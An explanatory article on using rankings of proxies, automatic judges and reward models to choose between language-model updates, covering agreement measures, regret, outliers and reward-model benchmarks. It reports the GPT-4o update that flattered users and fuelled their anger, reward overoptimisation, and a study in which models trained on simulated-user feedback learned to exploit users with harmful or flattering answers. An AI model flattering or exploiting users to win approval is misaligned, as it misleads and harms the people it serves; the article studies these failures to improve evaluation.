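# Ranking-based evaluation of training signals: when it can be trusted to choose between model updates

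## What is being ranked, and what the ranking decides

Ranking-based evaluation means choosing between AI models, or between the measurements that guide their training, by their order on a test and not by the size of their scores. Developers of language models rely on it because what they care about, such as whether using the model leaves people better off, usually takes too long or costs too much to measure for every version.

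Typically, a team has a model in service, the *incumbent*, and several changed versions that might replace it, the *candidate updates*. A candidate may differ from the incumbent a great deal (new training data, another round of fine-tuning) or very little (an edited prompt, or a later checkpoint, which is a saved state of the same training run). The team wants the candidate that does best on its *target*, the outcome it cares about, but it cannot measure the target for all of them. So it ranks the candidates by a *proxy*, something easier to measure, and keeps the top one. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual reason is that human evaluation is the accepted standard for free-form text, but nobody can run it on each new iteration while trying out settings. By the paper's count, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation (training a model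 on human preferences) report results from only one automatic evaluator, AlpacaEval.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a decision of this kind that went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, by combining several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial on their own. The offline evaluations, which the company treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", generally looked good, and a small live trial with users also favoured the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive evaluation and trial results. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days.

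### Training signals

A *training signal* is the quantity that training raises or lowers. It can be a loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits its training examples. It can also be the result of an automatic test that runs a program or checks the final answer to an arithmetic problem, or the score from a *reward model*, a separate model trained to score preferred answers higher.

Reinforcement learning uses such a signal in a loop. The language model in training, called the *policy*, defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy produces some answers, the signal scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write the objective as the expected value of a proxy reward r_P(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is an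 answer that the policy generates. The developer wants a high expected value of the ground truth reward r_G(x, y), which would capture the intended behaviour exactly but which people can rarely write down. Automatic tests also fall short of the ground truth reward. Graders for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and unit tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

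Production systems combine several signals, and how they are weighted matters as much as which ones are included. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Reward models learn from pairs. For each prompt, a person or an automatic procedure compares two answers and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, the formula puts the probability that the first one wins at

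P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) therefore treats the true reward as recoverable only up to an additive constant.

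They also point out that a reward model has little evidence about each answer. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, more than 26,000 per model on average. A reward model's training data typically contain each answer in only one comparison, so the reward model has to generalise from features of the text. Some preferences also do not fit the formula at all. For example, if people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the formula, the best-fitting reward model depends on which answers were compared. Two teams could therefore get different training signals from the same annotators by showing them different pairs.

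### Answers, signals and finished models

People in this field use "ranking" for three operations, and it is easy to mistake a good result in one for a good result in another.

Answer ranking orders several answers to a single prompt by the scores a signal gives them. The usual measure of success is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer comes first.

Signal ranking compares reward models on a benchmark to help a developer choose which one to use. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model that picks the correct answer most often ranks first. Malik and colleagues found that the ranking works well for choosing a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on that task across 113 reward models. It worked badly for reinforcement learning,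 where highly ranked reward models often failed to improve the policy when they came from a different base model than the policy did.

Model ranking orders whole models to decide which candidate update ships. In robotics, *RACE* (2026) considers a developer who keeps the checkpoint of a robot's control policy with the highest offline score. Computing that score requires no trial runs, whereas measuring a checkpoint's true success rate requires physical or simulated ones. *Don't stop me now* (2026) considers the common case in which a team keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data, although it cares about some other metric. For language models, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) evaluates 80 metrics that take little compute as predictors of how models will rank on six hard benchmarks. Even the best single metric, picked with hindsight, reached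 an average rank correlation of 0.62 (1 would be the same order, 0 no relation), ranging from 0.43 to 0.81 across benchmarks.

Ranking answers well does not guarantee ranking models well, as an invented example shows. Candidates A and B each answer the same 100 prompts. B's answer is better on 60 of them and A's on 40, so B is the better model. Two automatic judges compare the answers. The accurate judge gets 85 comparisons right, but all 15 of its mistakes favour A, perhaps because A writes longer answers. The erratic judge gets only 70 right, and its error rate is 30% whichever candidate has the better answer.

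| | Accurate judge (85% right) | Erratic judge (70% right) |
|---|---|---|
| B really better (60 prompts) | B wins 45, A wins 15 | B wins 42, A wins 18 |
| A really better (40 prompts) | B wins 0, A wins 40 | B wins 12, A wins 28 |
| Total | B 45, A 55 | B 54, A 46 |
| Model the team keeps | A (wrong) | B (right) |

Let p be the share of prompts on which B is really better, and let e be a judge's error rate. If e is the same in both directions, B's measured share differs from one half by (p − ½)(1 − 2e). Such errors shrink B's margin over one half, here from 10 points to 4, but cannot reverse it while e is below one half. If the errors are uneven, B loses its lead when the mistakes against it outnumber the mistakes in its favour by more than its true margin, which is 10 prompts in the example. Had B been better on only 52 prompts, three mistakes against it and none in its favour would have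 been enough. Candidate updates tend to be similar to one another, so small margins are normal.

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) make the argument about lopsided errors and test it by having 48 judges (reward models, and language models under various prompts) rank 63 systems. Judges that scored higher on the original RewardBench, a test of answer ranking, did not always rank the systems more accurately. Part of that mismatch may be due to some reward models being overfitted to RewardBench.

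A judge can also be more reliable at ranking models than at judging single answers. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), on language models as judges of mathematical reasoning, reports that they were better at saying which of two models was better at a task than at judging any one answer. Results for more recent judges are mixed. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five of them re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems. Every judge agreed poorly with the human vote on single contests, with a median kappa of 0.22 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Yet two of the cheaper judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, put the nine systems in nearly the human order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. GPT-6 Luna's rank correlation was 0.17, and it also favoured Anthropic's systems much more strongly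 than the voters did. Each contest has only one voter, so some of the low agreement is probably noise in the votes, which averages out over many contests, unlike a judge's bias towards one developer's models.

### The case for ranking

Ranking is practical because people can say which of two answers is better even when they could not give either a numerical score. Shang and colleagues say a main reason ranking accuracy is popular is that it requires preference labels, which annotators can supply, and no access to the ground truth reward.

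Ranking also removes arbitrary differences of scale. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gives the example of a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still puts the class in the right order. In its tests on nine models, even the best-aligned judges gave scores up to 5 points away from the human ones, but most judges had rank correlations with the human order above 0.7. A team might therefore be able to use such judges to choose which model to keep, even though publishing their scores would be a problem.

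The strongest argument for ranking is that choosing between options requires only their order. Sun and colleagues argue that if a reward model's purpose is to identify the best answer, any score that rises whenever the true reward rises is enough, however distorted its scale, because the same answer is best under every such score.

The argument is sound for picking one answer out of several, but it does not automatically apply to picking a model. If model A's two answers score 5 and 5, and model B's score 2 and 9, B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. Taking the square root of every score keeps the answers in the same order, but A now averages 2.24 and B 2.21, so A wins. The average depends on the scale of the scores, which ranking was supposed to make irrelevant. Training also depends on the scale, because it reinforces an answer that scores far above the policy's current average more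 strongly than one that scores just above it.

A ranking also doesn't show how much better one candidate is than another. If the top two are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Regret measures that difference as the amount of the target lost by following the proxy's choice. The size of the gain matters more when replacing an incumbent, because every replacement carries some risk of faults that nobody tested for. Ranking is therefore better suited to choosing among candidates than to deciding whether to replace the incumbent.

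### Four questions about a winning candidate

Anyone whose ranking puts a new candidate first has four things to settle, preferably in order, before acting on it.

If a proxy and its target rank a wide range of models in a similar order, that is weak evidence that they will agree on models that are close in quality. Xu and colleagues found that the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human rankings over all the models they compared, but only 0.20 over pairs less than 2 points apart. Recent papers claim improvements of about 2 points. Agreement should therefore be measured among models as similar as the candidates being compared.

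A candidate may lead only because the prompts happened to favor it. The erratic judge above chose correctly by 54 to 46, a margin that chance could easily produce on 100 prompts. Human votes have the same problem. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems in which voters preferred one side at least 60% of the time, and for eight of those pairs it took 50 or more votes to get a stable answer about which side voters preferred.

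Teams choose between model updates repeatedly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it often built an update from many small adjustments that it tested separately. If the same test is used for every choice, its chance errors accumulate in the selected model, and a margin that would be convincing in a single comparison is weaker evidence in a series of them.

A ranking is harder to trust when a candidate was trained on the proxy used to rank it. Using a proxy to select among finished models is milder than training on it. A model trained on a score may have found ways to raise the score without serving the target, and if training on the score continues, the target can stop improving or fall, which is called overoptimisation. The GPT-4o update was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI also counts among the metrics in its live trials. OpenAI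 concluded that those trials lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The overlap would have made the problem worse, because a model rewarded for winning approval was then tested partly on approval.

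## Measuring how far a proxy's ranking agrees with the target

To check a proxy, a team needs target scores for some candidates. It might pay for a full human evaluation of eight past checkpoints, score the same eight with the proxy, and compare the two rankings. Several formulas can measure how well the rankings agree, and the choice of formula can change which of two proxies scores better.

### The measures and the decisions they suit

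With n candidates there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if the proxy and the target put the same candidate ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. If C pairs are concordant, D are discordant and there are no ties, then

ranking accuracy = C / N

Kendall's τ = (C − D) / N.

Because C + D = N, ranking accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, so the two measures carry the same information. A τ of 0.5 means that the proxy orders 75% of pairs correctly, and a τ of 0 means 50%, the same as guessing. Ranking accuracy suits a team that compares two models at a time, such as a candidate and the incumbent, because it estimates how often the proxy picks the better one.

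Spearman's ρ works with positions. For each candidate, let d be the difference between its position in the proxy's order and its position in the target's order. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Squaring the rank differences makes a candidate five places out count 25 times as much as a candidate one place out. This weighting suits decisions that use the whole list, such as dividing a compute budget among candidates by rank. Pearson's r, used in much of the older literature, correlates the scores rather than the ranks, so it also depends on the distances between scores.

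A team that keeps only the winner should look at regret:

regret = highest target score of any candidate − target score of the proxy's first choice.

If the team uses the proxy to draw up a shortlist of k candidates and then evaluates the shortlist properly, the relevant quantity is top-k regret:

top-k regret = highest target score of any candidate − highest target score among the proxy's first k choices.

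Both come in the target's own units, so a team can weigh the loss against the price of a better evaluation.

### Eight candidates

Suppose eight candidates have true scores of 80, 70, 65, 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40. One proxy gets the order right except that it swaps the top two. Another gets the top two right and reverses the other six.

| | Swaps the top two | Reverses the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Discordant pairs (of 28) | 1 | 15 |
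| Σd² | 2 | 70 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| Ranking accuracy | 96% | 46% |
| Regret | 10 points | 0 |
| Top-2 regret | 0 | 0 |

The swapping proxy scores higher than the reversing proxy on all three agreement measures, but the update it picks is 10 points worse than the best one. A random pick would lose 21.9 points on average, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.98 still loses almost half as much as chance. If the incumbent scores 72, choosing with the swapping proxy is also a false acceptance, because the team adopts an update that scores 2 points below the incumbent when the best one would have gained 8. The reversing proxy orders pairs slightly worse than guessing would, but it loses no points because it picks the best update.

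Preferring the reversing proxy for the next round would still be rash, because a proxy that orders six candidates backwards may well have got the top two right by luck. Regret in a single round depends almost entirely on which candidate came first, so it is a noisy measure of a proxy. A correlation is steadier because it uses every candidate. Regret becomes informative when a team can average it over many rounds or benchmarks.

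To rank variants of a model without an answer key, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *NEX*, scored each variant by its pattern of neuron activity while it worked through 100 unlabelled problems. They tested this score on four families of about 20 merged models and five benchmarks, and averaged the Pearson correlations over the 20 combinations of family and benchmark.

| Proxy | Correlation with accuracy | Regret (percentage points) |
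|---|---|---|
| Neuron-activity score | 0.778 | 2.67 |
| Length of the answers | 0.743 | 6.22 |
| Average log-probability of the answers | 0.074 | 8.96 |

Answer length correlates with the target almost as well as the neuron score does, but choosing models by it more than doubles the regret. Higher correlation also did not mean lower regret when comparing model families. The neuron score had a correlation of 0.782 and a regret of 5.70 points in one family, but a correlation of only 0.601 and a regret of 2.05 points in another. The lower regret may partly reflect how similar the second family's models were, since a bad choice loses few points when all the options are nearly equal. Regret should therefore be reported alongside the regret of a random pick.

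### Candidates that are easy to order

Very bad candidates raise a proxy's correlation with the target because almost any proxy can rank them last. Suppose four of eight candidates are good and four are clearly bad, and a proxy separates the two groups perfectly but orders each group at random. It correctly orders all 16 pairs that contain one good and one bad candidate and, on average, half of the 12 pairs within groups. Its expected ranking accuracy is 79% and its expected ρ is 0.76. But the team will choose only among the four good candidates, which the proxy ranks no better than chance.

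This has happened in machine translation, where the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared automatic metrics with human ratings every year since 2007. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 results. Of the 22 English–German systems, two were far worse than the rest. BLEU, the field's standard metric, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.97 over all 22 systems and 0.81 without those two. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares a translation directly with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Nearly all of YiSi-2's apparent agreement with humans came from giving one very bad system a low score.

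Pearson's r exaggerates this effect because its formula includes an outlier's distance from the other candidates. Spearman's ρ uses only ranks, so a terrible candidate simply counts as last. But rank measures are also affected when there are several bad candidates, as the calculation with four good and four bad candidates shows.

Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores alone. They divide each system's distance from the median score by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and remove the system if the result exceeds 2.5. In the eight-candidate example, the best candidate reaches only about 1.5 and would stay in. They warn against reporting only the correlation calculated without outliers. In English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. Both figures belong in a report,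 because removing outliers can hide the fact that a proxy ranks a bad candidate first.

The same problem occurs when AI agents do the ranking. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had agents choose five sets of training data and rank them by how well a model trained on each would perform, then trained a small model on each set to check. On a tool-use benchmark, Claude Opus 5's rankings had an average ρ of 0.77 over three runs, but it never ranked the best set first. The set it ranked last averaged 31.1%, while its top three averaged between 35.4% and 36.4%, so much of the correlation probably came from recognising the weakest data. GPT-6 Astra's average ρ was only slightly higher at 0.83, but it ranked the best set first every time. With five sets and three runs, some of that difference could be luck.

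### Candidates that are close together

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft, 2021) reports the largest test of metrics on choices between two systems, with 2.3 million collected human ratings of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. Many of its comparisons set an improved candidate against the incumbent, the best system so far.

They used ranking accuracy because a metric's scale can differ from one language pair to another. A given lead in COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, does not mean the same thing in every language, and pooling such leads in one correlation would mix up the scales. The sign of the lead avoids the problem. For each pair of systems they checked whether the metric and the average human rating favoured the same one:

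accuracy = (pairs where the metric's difference and the human difference have the same sign) / (all pairs).

They then split the pairs by how clearly the human ratings separated the two systems. The last row below follows from their other figures by subtraction.

| System pairs | Number | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Very clear human preference (p < 0.001) | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
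| Weaker but significant preference | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| No significant preference | 1,627 | about 70% | about 60% |

On the easiest pairs, both metrics look excellent and differ by less than 5 points. On the closer pairs that humans could still separate, BLEU is wrong about one time in four and COMET about one time in eleven. A team that tested metrics only on easy pairs would have little reason to prefer COMET. The bottom row is harder to interpret because the human ranking of those pairs may depend on which sentences the annotators happened to see, and some of the disagreements may be the annotators' errors. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions.

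Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Across 78 significantly different pairs tested on parliamentary discussions, COMET reached 93.6% accuracy and BLEU 61.5%. BLEU's accuracy on news articles would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on these discussions.

Summarisation has the same difficulty. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) computed Kendall's τ only on pairs of systems with similar metric scores. On SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries, a fifth of the system pairs are less than 0.5 points apart on ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. On those pairs τ is about 0.08, which is a ranking accuracy of 54% by the identity above.

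Kocmi and colleagues define closeness by the human ratings, which helps measure how sensitive a metric is. The summarisation study defines it by the metric's own score, which is usually more useful for making a decision because a team can see only the gap in the metric's scores. The fall in AlpacaEval's correlation that Xu and colleagues found also came from pairs with a small gap.

Low agreement on pairs with a small proxy gap does little harm if the candidates are also almost equal on the target, but they may not be. Measuring regret on those pairs would show whether the disagreement does harm.

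One response is to accept an update only if its lead on the proxy is large. Mathur and colleagues examined this option for the leading translation metrics and found no satisfactory threshold. A threshold high enough to prevent false acceptances required unrealistically large improvements. Lowering it enough to accept every real improvement also accepted too many changes that human raters did not find better. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) studied how the size of a metric's lead relates to its accuracy, using a proprietary Microsoft dataset much larger than any public one.

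The translation field has since changed how it scores metrics. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces the change from Pearson's correlation to pairwise ranking accuracy, and then to soft pairwise accuracy, the official measure for ranking systems at WMT in 2024. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) explains that the soft version takes statistical significance into account on both sides. For each pair, a permutation test turns the human ratings into a confidence h that one system is better and turns the metric's scores into a confidence m. The pair then contributes

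1 − |h − m|

and the measure is the average over pairs. If the human ratings give 0.55 and the metric gives 0.45, ordinary ranking accuracy counts a complete miss, whereas the soft version gives 0.9. If they give 0.95 and 0.05, the pair earns 0.1. The IWSLT 2026 metrics task for speech translation, whose measures *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) adopts, also uses it to compare systems.

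Soft accuracy handles near-ties but does not solve the problem of easy candidates. When the human ratings and the metric both rank a bad system below a better one with certainty, the pair scores 1, so having many weak systems in the pool still raises the average.

### Too few candidates

Four candidates can be ordered in 24 ways. Four of these orders have a ρ of 0.8 or more (the correct order and the three with one neighbouring pair swapped), so a proxy that orders candidates at random has a one in six chance of appearing to agree closely with the target. With eight candidates, the chance is below 2%.

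Mathur and colleagues show how unstable such small sets can be. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over those ranked first to fourth, although the two sets share three of their four systems. WMT's organisers had earlier reported that in seven of 18 language pairs, metrics agreed less and less with humans as the comparison narrowed to the best systems. Mathur and colleagues reply that this could be an effect of small samples, and that the 10 to 15 systems typical of a language pair are too few to tell. Measuring agreement only among the top few candidates of one round has the same problem.

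A simple check is to recompute ρ with one candidate left out at a time. For the proxy that reverses the lower six of the eight candidates, leaving out the best candidate lowers ρ from 0.17 to −0.25.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, applied this check to safety benchmarks. They trained 11 models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful or flattering answers, and tested whether a model's earlier benchmark scores predicted how far it would learn to exploit those users. In a political question-answering setting, models with better scores on a sycophancy benchmark tended to exploit users less (ρ = −0.57). The paper reports that leaving out a single model could eliminate or reverse this correlation.

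That claim needs caution because one of the numbers behind it is probably wrong. The paper gives a leave-one-out range of −0.03 to 0.44, but dropping one of 11 models can raise a ρ of −0.57 only to about −0.43. The leave-one-out check gave a more consistent result in a therapy-chatbot setting, where larger models learned less exploitation. ρ was −0.84 in that setting and stayed between −0.94 and −0.82 whichever model the team left out.

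### Ties

Suppose a proxy gives only a pass or a fail, and passes the top four of the eight candidates. It orders 16 pairs correctly and ties the other 12. Its ranking accuracy is 57% if ties count as errors, 79% if each tie counts as half correct, and 100% if ties are dropped. Under all three methods, the team must still choose among the four candidates that passed without any help from the proxy, and a random pick loses 11.25 points on average.

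A common correction, Kendall's τ-b, adjusts the denominator. If T_p pairs are tied on the proxy and T_t on the target, then

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T_p)(N − T_t)).

The pass/fail proxy scores 16/√(16 × 28), or 0.76. This figure fairly describes how far the proxy's order agrees with the target, but it does not show the four-way tie at the top.

Papers handle ties differently. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* counts a tie as an error when a metric has to tell a correct translation from an incorrect one. Zhang and colleagues give tied sets their average rank when they calculate ρ, and accept either set as correct if two tie for best. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* notes that ties seldom matter for whole translation systems, because averages over many translations rarely coincide. Ties matter more on short benchmarks. A test with 30 pass/fail questions has only 31 possible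 scores, so there will often be ties among eight similar checkpoints.

### Order and calibration

Calibration is how close a proxy's scores are to the true values, and mean absolute error is a common measure of it. Suppose three candidates have true scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A judge that scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 ranks them correctly but has a mean absolute error of 0.27. A second judge that scores them 0.70, 0.65 and 0.75 has an error of only 0.07 but ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly.

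*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic judges of AI agents and found that the one that ranked attempts better scored them less accurately. Both judges were the same small language model, but one followed a generic, hand-written rubric and the other followed a rubric that the researchers had refined automatically against attempts with known outcomes. On 56 online-shopping attempts, each with a true score between 0 and 1, the refined rubric gave a better ranking (a Spearman correlation of 0.410, against 0.370 for the generic rubric) but less accurate scores (a mean absolute error of 0.336, against 0.288). According to the paper, the refined rubric led to more decisive scores, often 0.2 or 1.0, which improved the ranking but moved the scores further from the true ones, which were smoothly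 graded.

Quinn and colleagues recommend the refined rubric for comparing agents and advise against using it for absolute scores. The evidence is stronger for the advice against absolute scores. The 95% interval for the difference in error is 0.018 to 0.083, so the generic rubric's advantage is unlikely to be chance. They give no interval for the difference in correlation. With 56 cases, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the refined rubric's lead of 0.04 could easily disappear in a new sample.

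Eshuijs and colleagues used a language model to score how harmful their models' answers were. On 150 answers, its ranking agreed with the human annotators' rankings about as well as those rankings agreed with each other (mean ρ of 0.831, against 0.822). But in two of the three settings, it rated the answers as less harmful than the annotators did. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use its scores to track changes during training and warn against treating them as a measure of how safe the answers are.

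A team that only wants the best of several candidates can ignore a bias like that if it affects every candidate equally. The bias matters when the team applies a fixed threshold, such as rejecting any candidate whose average harm score exceeds 3 out of 10. If the judge scores harm too low, the team would accept candidates that human annotators would have put over the limit. Calibration also matters when a team accepts only updates that gain at least 2 points on the target, or adds several proxies together, because both depend on how much change in the target a proxy point represents.

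### What to report before trusting a proxy

A correlation alone leaves out most of what a team needs to know before using a proxy to choose an update. Three more figures provide much of the rest.

The report should give regret alongside the regret of a random pick. If the team can evaluate several finalists properly, the report should also give top-k regret, with k set to the number of finalists. When there are enough past rounds, the average regret over those rounds is much more informative than the regret from any single round.

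It should also give an interval. A bootstrap, which Kocmi and colleagues use for their accuracies, recomputes the measure on many random redraws of the data and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. The interval reflects only the variation in what the team redraws. Eshuijs and colleagues redrew the training runs of the same 11 models and got an interval of −0.76 to −0.36 for the sycophancy correlation, which accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of those 11 models. A team that wants to know how a proxy will do on new candidates has to redraw the candidates, and when it has very few, the leave-one-out range is a useful supplement. Redrawing candidates doesn't remove sampling error in the test scores.

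The report should also give agreement among the leading candidates alone. A single round has too few of them to show much, so it is better to pool pairs of candidates from many past rounds, using pairs whose proxy scores were about as close as those the team now has to judge.

The proxy that swaps the top two of eight candidates has a ρ of 0.98 and a regret of 10 points, compared with 21.9 for a random pick. Its ranking accuracy is 96% over all pairs and 67% over pairs among its top three. Its top-2 regret is zero, so it makes sense to fully evaluate its first two candidates before choosing between them.

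## Whether ranking accuracy predicts how well a reward model trains

A team about to start reinforcement learning often has several reward models to choose from and wants to know which would produce the best policy. Comparing their ranking accuracy on a benchmark takes less compute than training a policy with each one. To test whether this accuracy predicts the results of training, four groups of researchers have optimised policies with different reward models and compared the results with the benchmark scores.

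### How a benchmark scores a reward model

RewardBench 2 tests six skills: spotting factual errors, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and handling questions with several correct answers. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so they are less likely to be in reward models' training data. For five of the skills, the score is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

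The benchmark needs answers that can be objectively marked right or wrong. A program can check whether an answer follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". For factual questions, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge the answers and discarded the items where their judgments differed, about 30% of the total. They checked every mathematics item by hand.

The sixth skill uses prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well here if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and by more than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. Only this part of the benchmark considers the size of the scores as well as their order. Size matters for training because a reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would teach the policy to answer "red" every time.

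The overall score is the average of the six skill scores. Each skill is tested with between 102 and 495 prompts, so a prompt in the smallest set counts almost five times as much as one in the largest. A team that cares mostly about one skill should look at the separate scores. For example, the mathematics score was an especially good predictor of how well a reward model picked answers to mathematics and coding problems.

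The benchmark is a substitute for training a policy with each reward model and measuring the result, which takes far more compute. Malik and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Scoring 160 reward models on RewardBench 2 took about 30 GPU-hours in total, so one training run takes as many GPU-hours as benchmarking roughly 4,000 reward models.

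### Similar accuracy, different policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well one reward model could replace another that they treated as the ground truth. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of the preference labels flipped. Each model served as the ground truth for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of a proxy and a ground truth.

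They optimised the same starting model against each reward model in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model itself unchanged: the model writes n answers to a prompt (1,280 in this experiment), and the reward model picks the one to return. If J is the average true score of the answers, the measure of success was

share of gain kept = (J(optimised on the proxy) − J(start)) / (J(optimised on the truth) − J(start)).

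A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the truth, and a negative value means optimising on the proxy made the answers worse. One minus this share is the regret as a fraction of the available gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy on the original RewardBench and the share of gain kept was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak because reward models with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different results. Accuracy also did not reliably identify the best reward model. For each choice of truth, they found the rank of the policy trained with the most accurate reward model, then averaged 1/rank over all the choices. The average would be 1 if that policy were always the best and 0.5 if it were always second. With PPO it was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a policy picked at random from nine.

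The paper also works out what the link would be if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed, with variances σ_r² for the true scores and σ² for the noise. The share of any gain in the proxy score that is real is then

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

Ranking accuracy, a, depends on the same two variances, and the relation between d and a simplifies to

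d = sin²(π(a − ½)).

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90%, about nine-tenths is. Under these assumptions, two reward models with equal accuracy would be equally good to optimise. The best-of-n results include clear exceptions, so the errors cannot all be independent noise. A reward model may be reliable on ordinary answers but badly wrong about a rare kind that it scores very highly, and optimisation will favour that kind.

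This experiment is simpler than real conditions. Human annotators do not make mistakes at random, and since the "truth" was a reward model built in the same way as the proxies, any mistake that all ten shared would go unnoticed. The link was also weaker among reward models that differed in the amount of training data than among those that differed in the base model. Wen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the reward models trained on different amounts of data were so similar. A team choosing between reward models of similar quality has the same difficulty.

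### When all the reward models are fairly good

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, measures reward models on 12 metrics in 12 domains. One part contains 16,038 human votes comparing answers from 20 leading models. The other tests whether a reward model can pick a correct answer out of many similar ones, using 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions and 32 answers to each.

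To find out which metrics matter, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine popular reward models, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and they paired the highest-scored answer to each prompt with another at a randomly drawn rank. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models, so the policies differed only in which reward model scored the answers. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting models and some untrained ones, without seeing their names, and cast 12,190 votes over six days.

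The nine trained models scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's scale, and the untrained Llama scored 1178. The best model's 38-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the untrained model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained model, although the intervals overlap, so training with those four reward models may have brought no improvement. Larger reward models did not consistently lead to higher scores. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model led to a score of 1204, the 20-billion-parameter version to 1173, and the largest of the nine, with 340 billion parameters, to the lowest score, 1172.

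Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations of reward models and human judgments of the trained models. The best predictor was accuracy at picking the answer that people preferred. Scoring each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak category during training.

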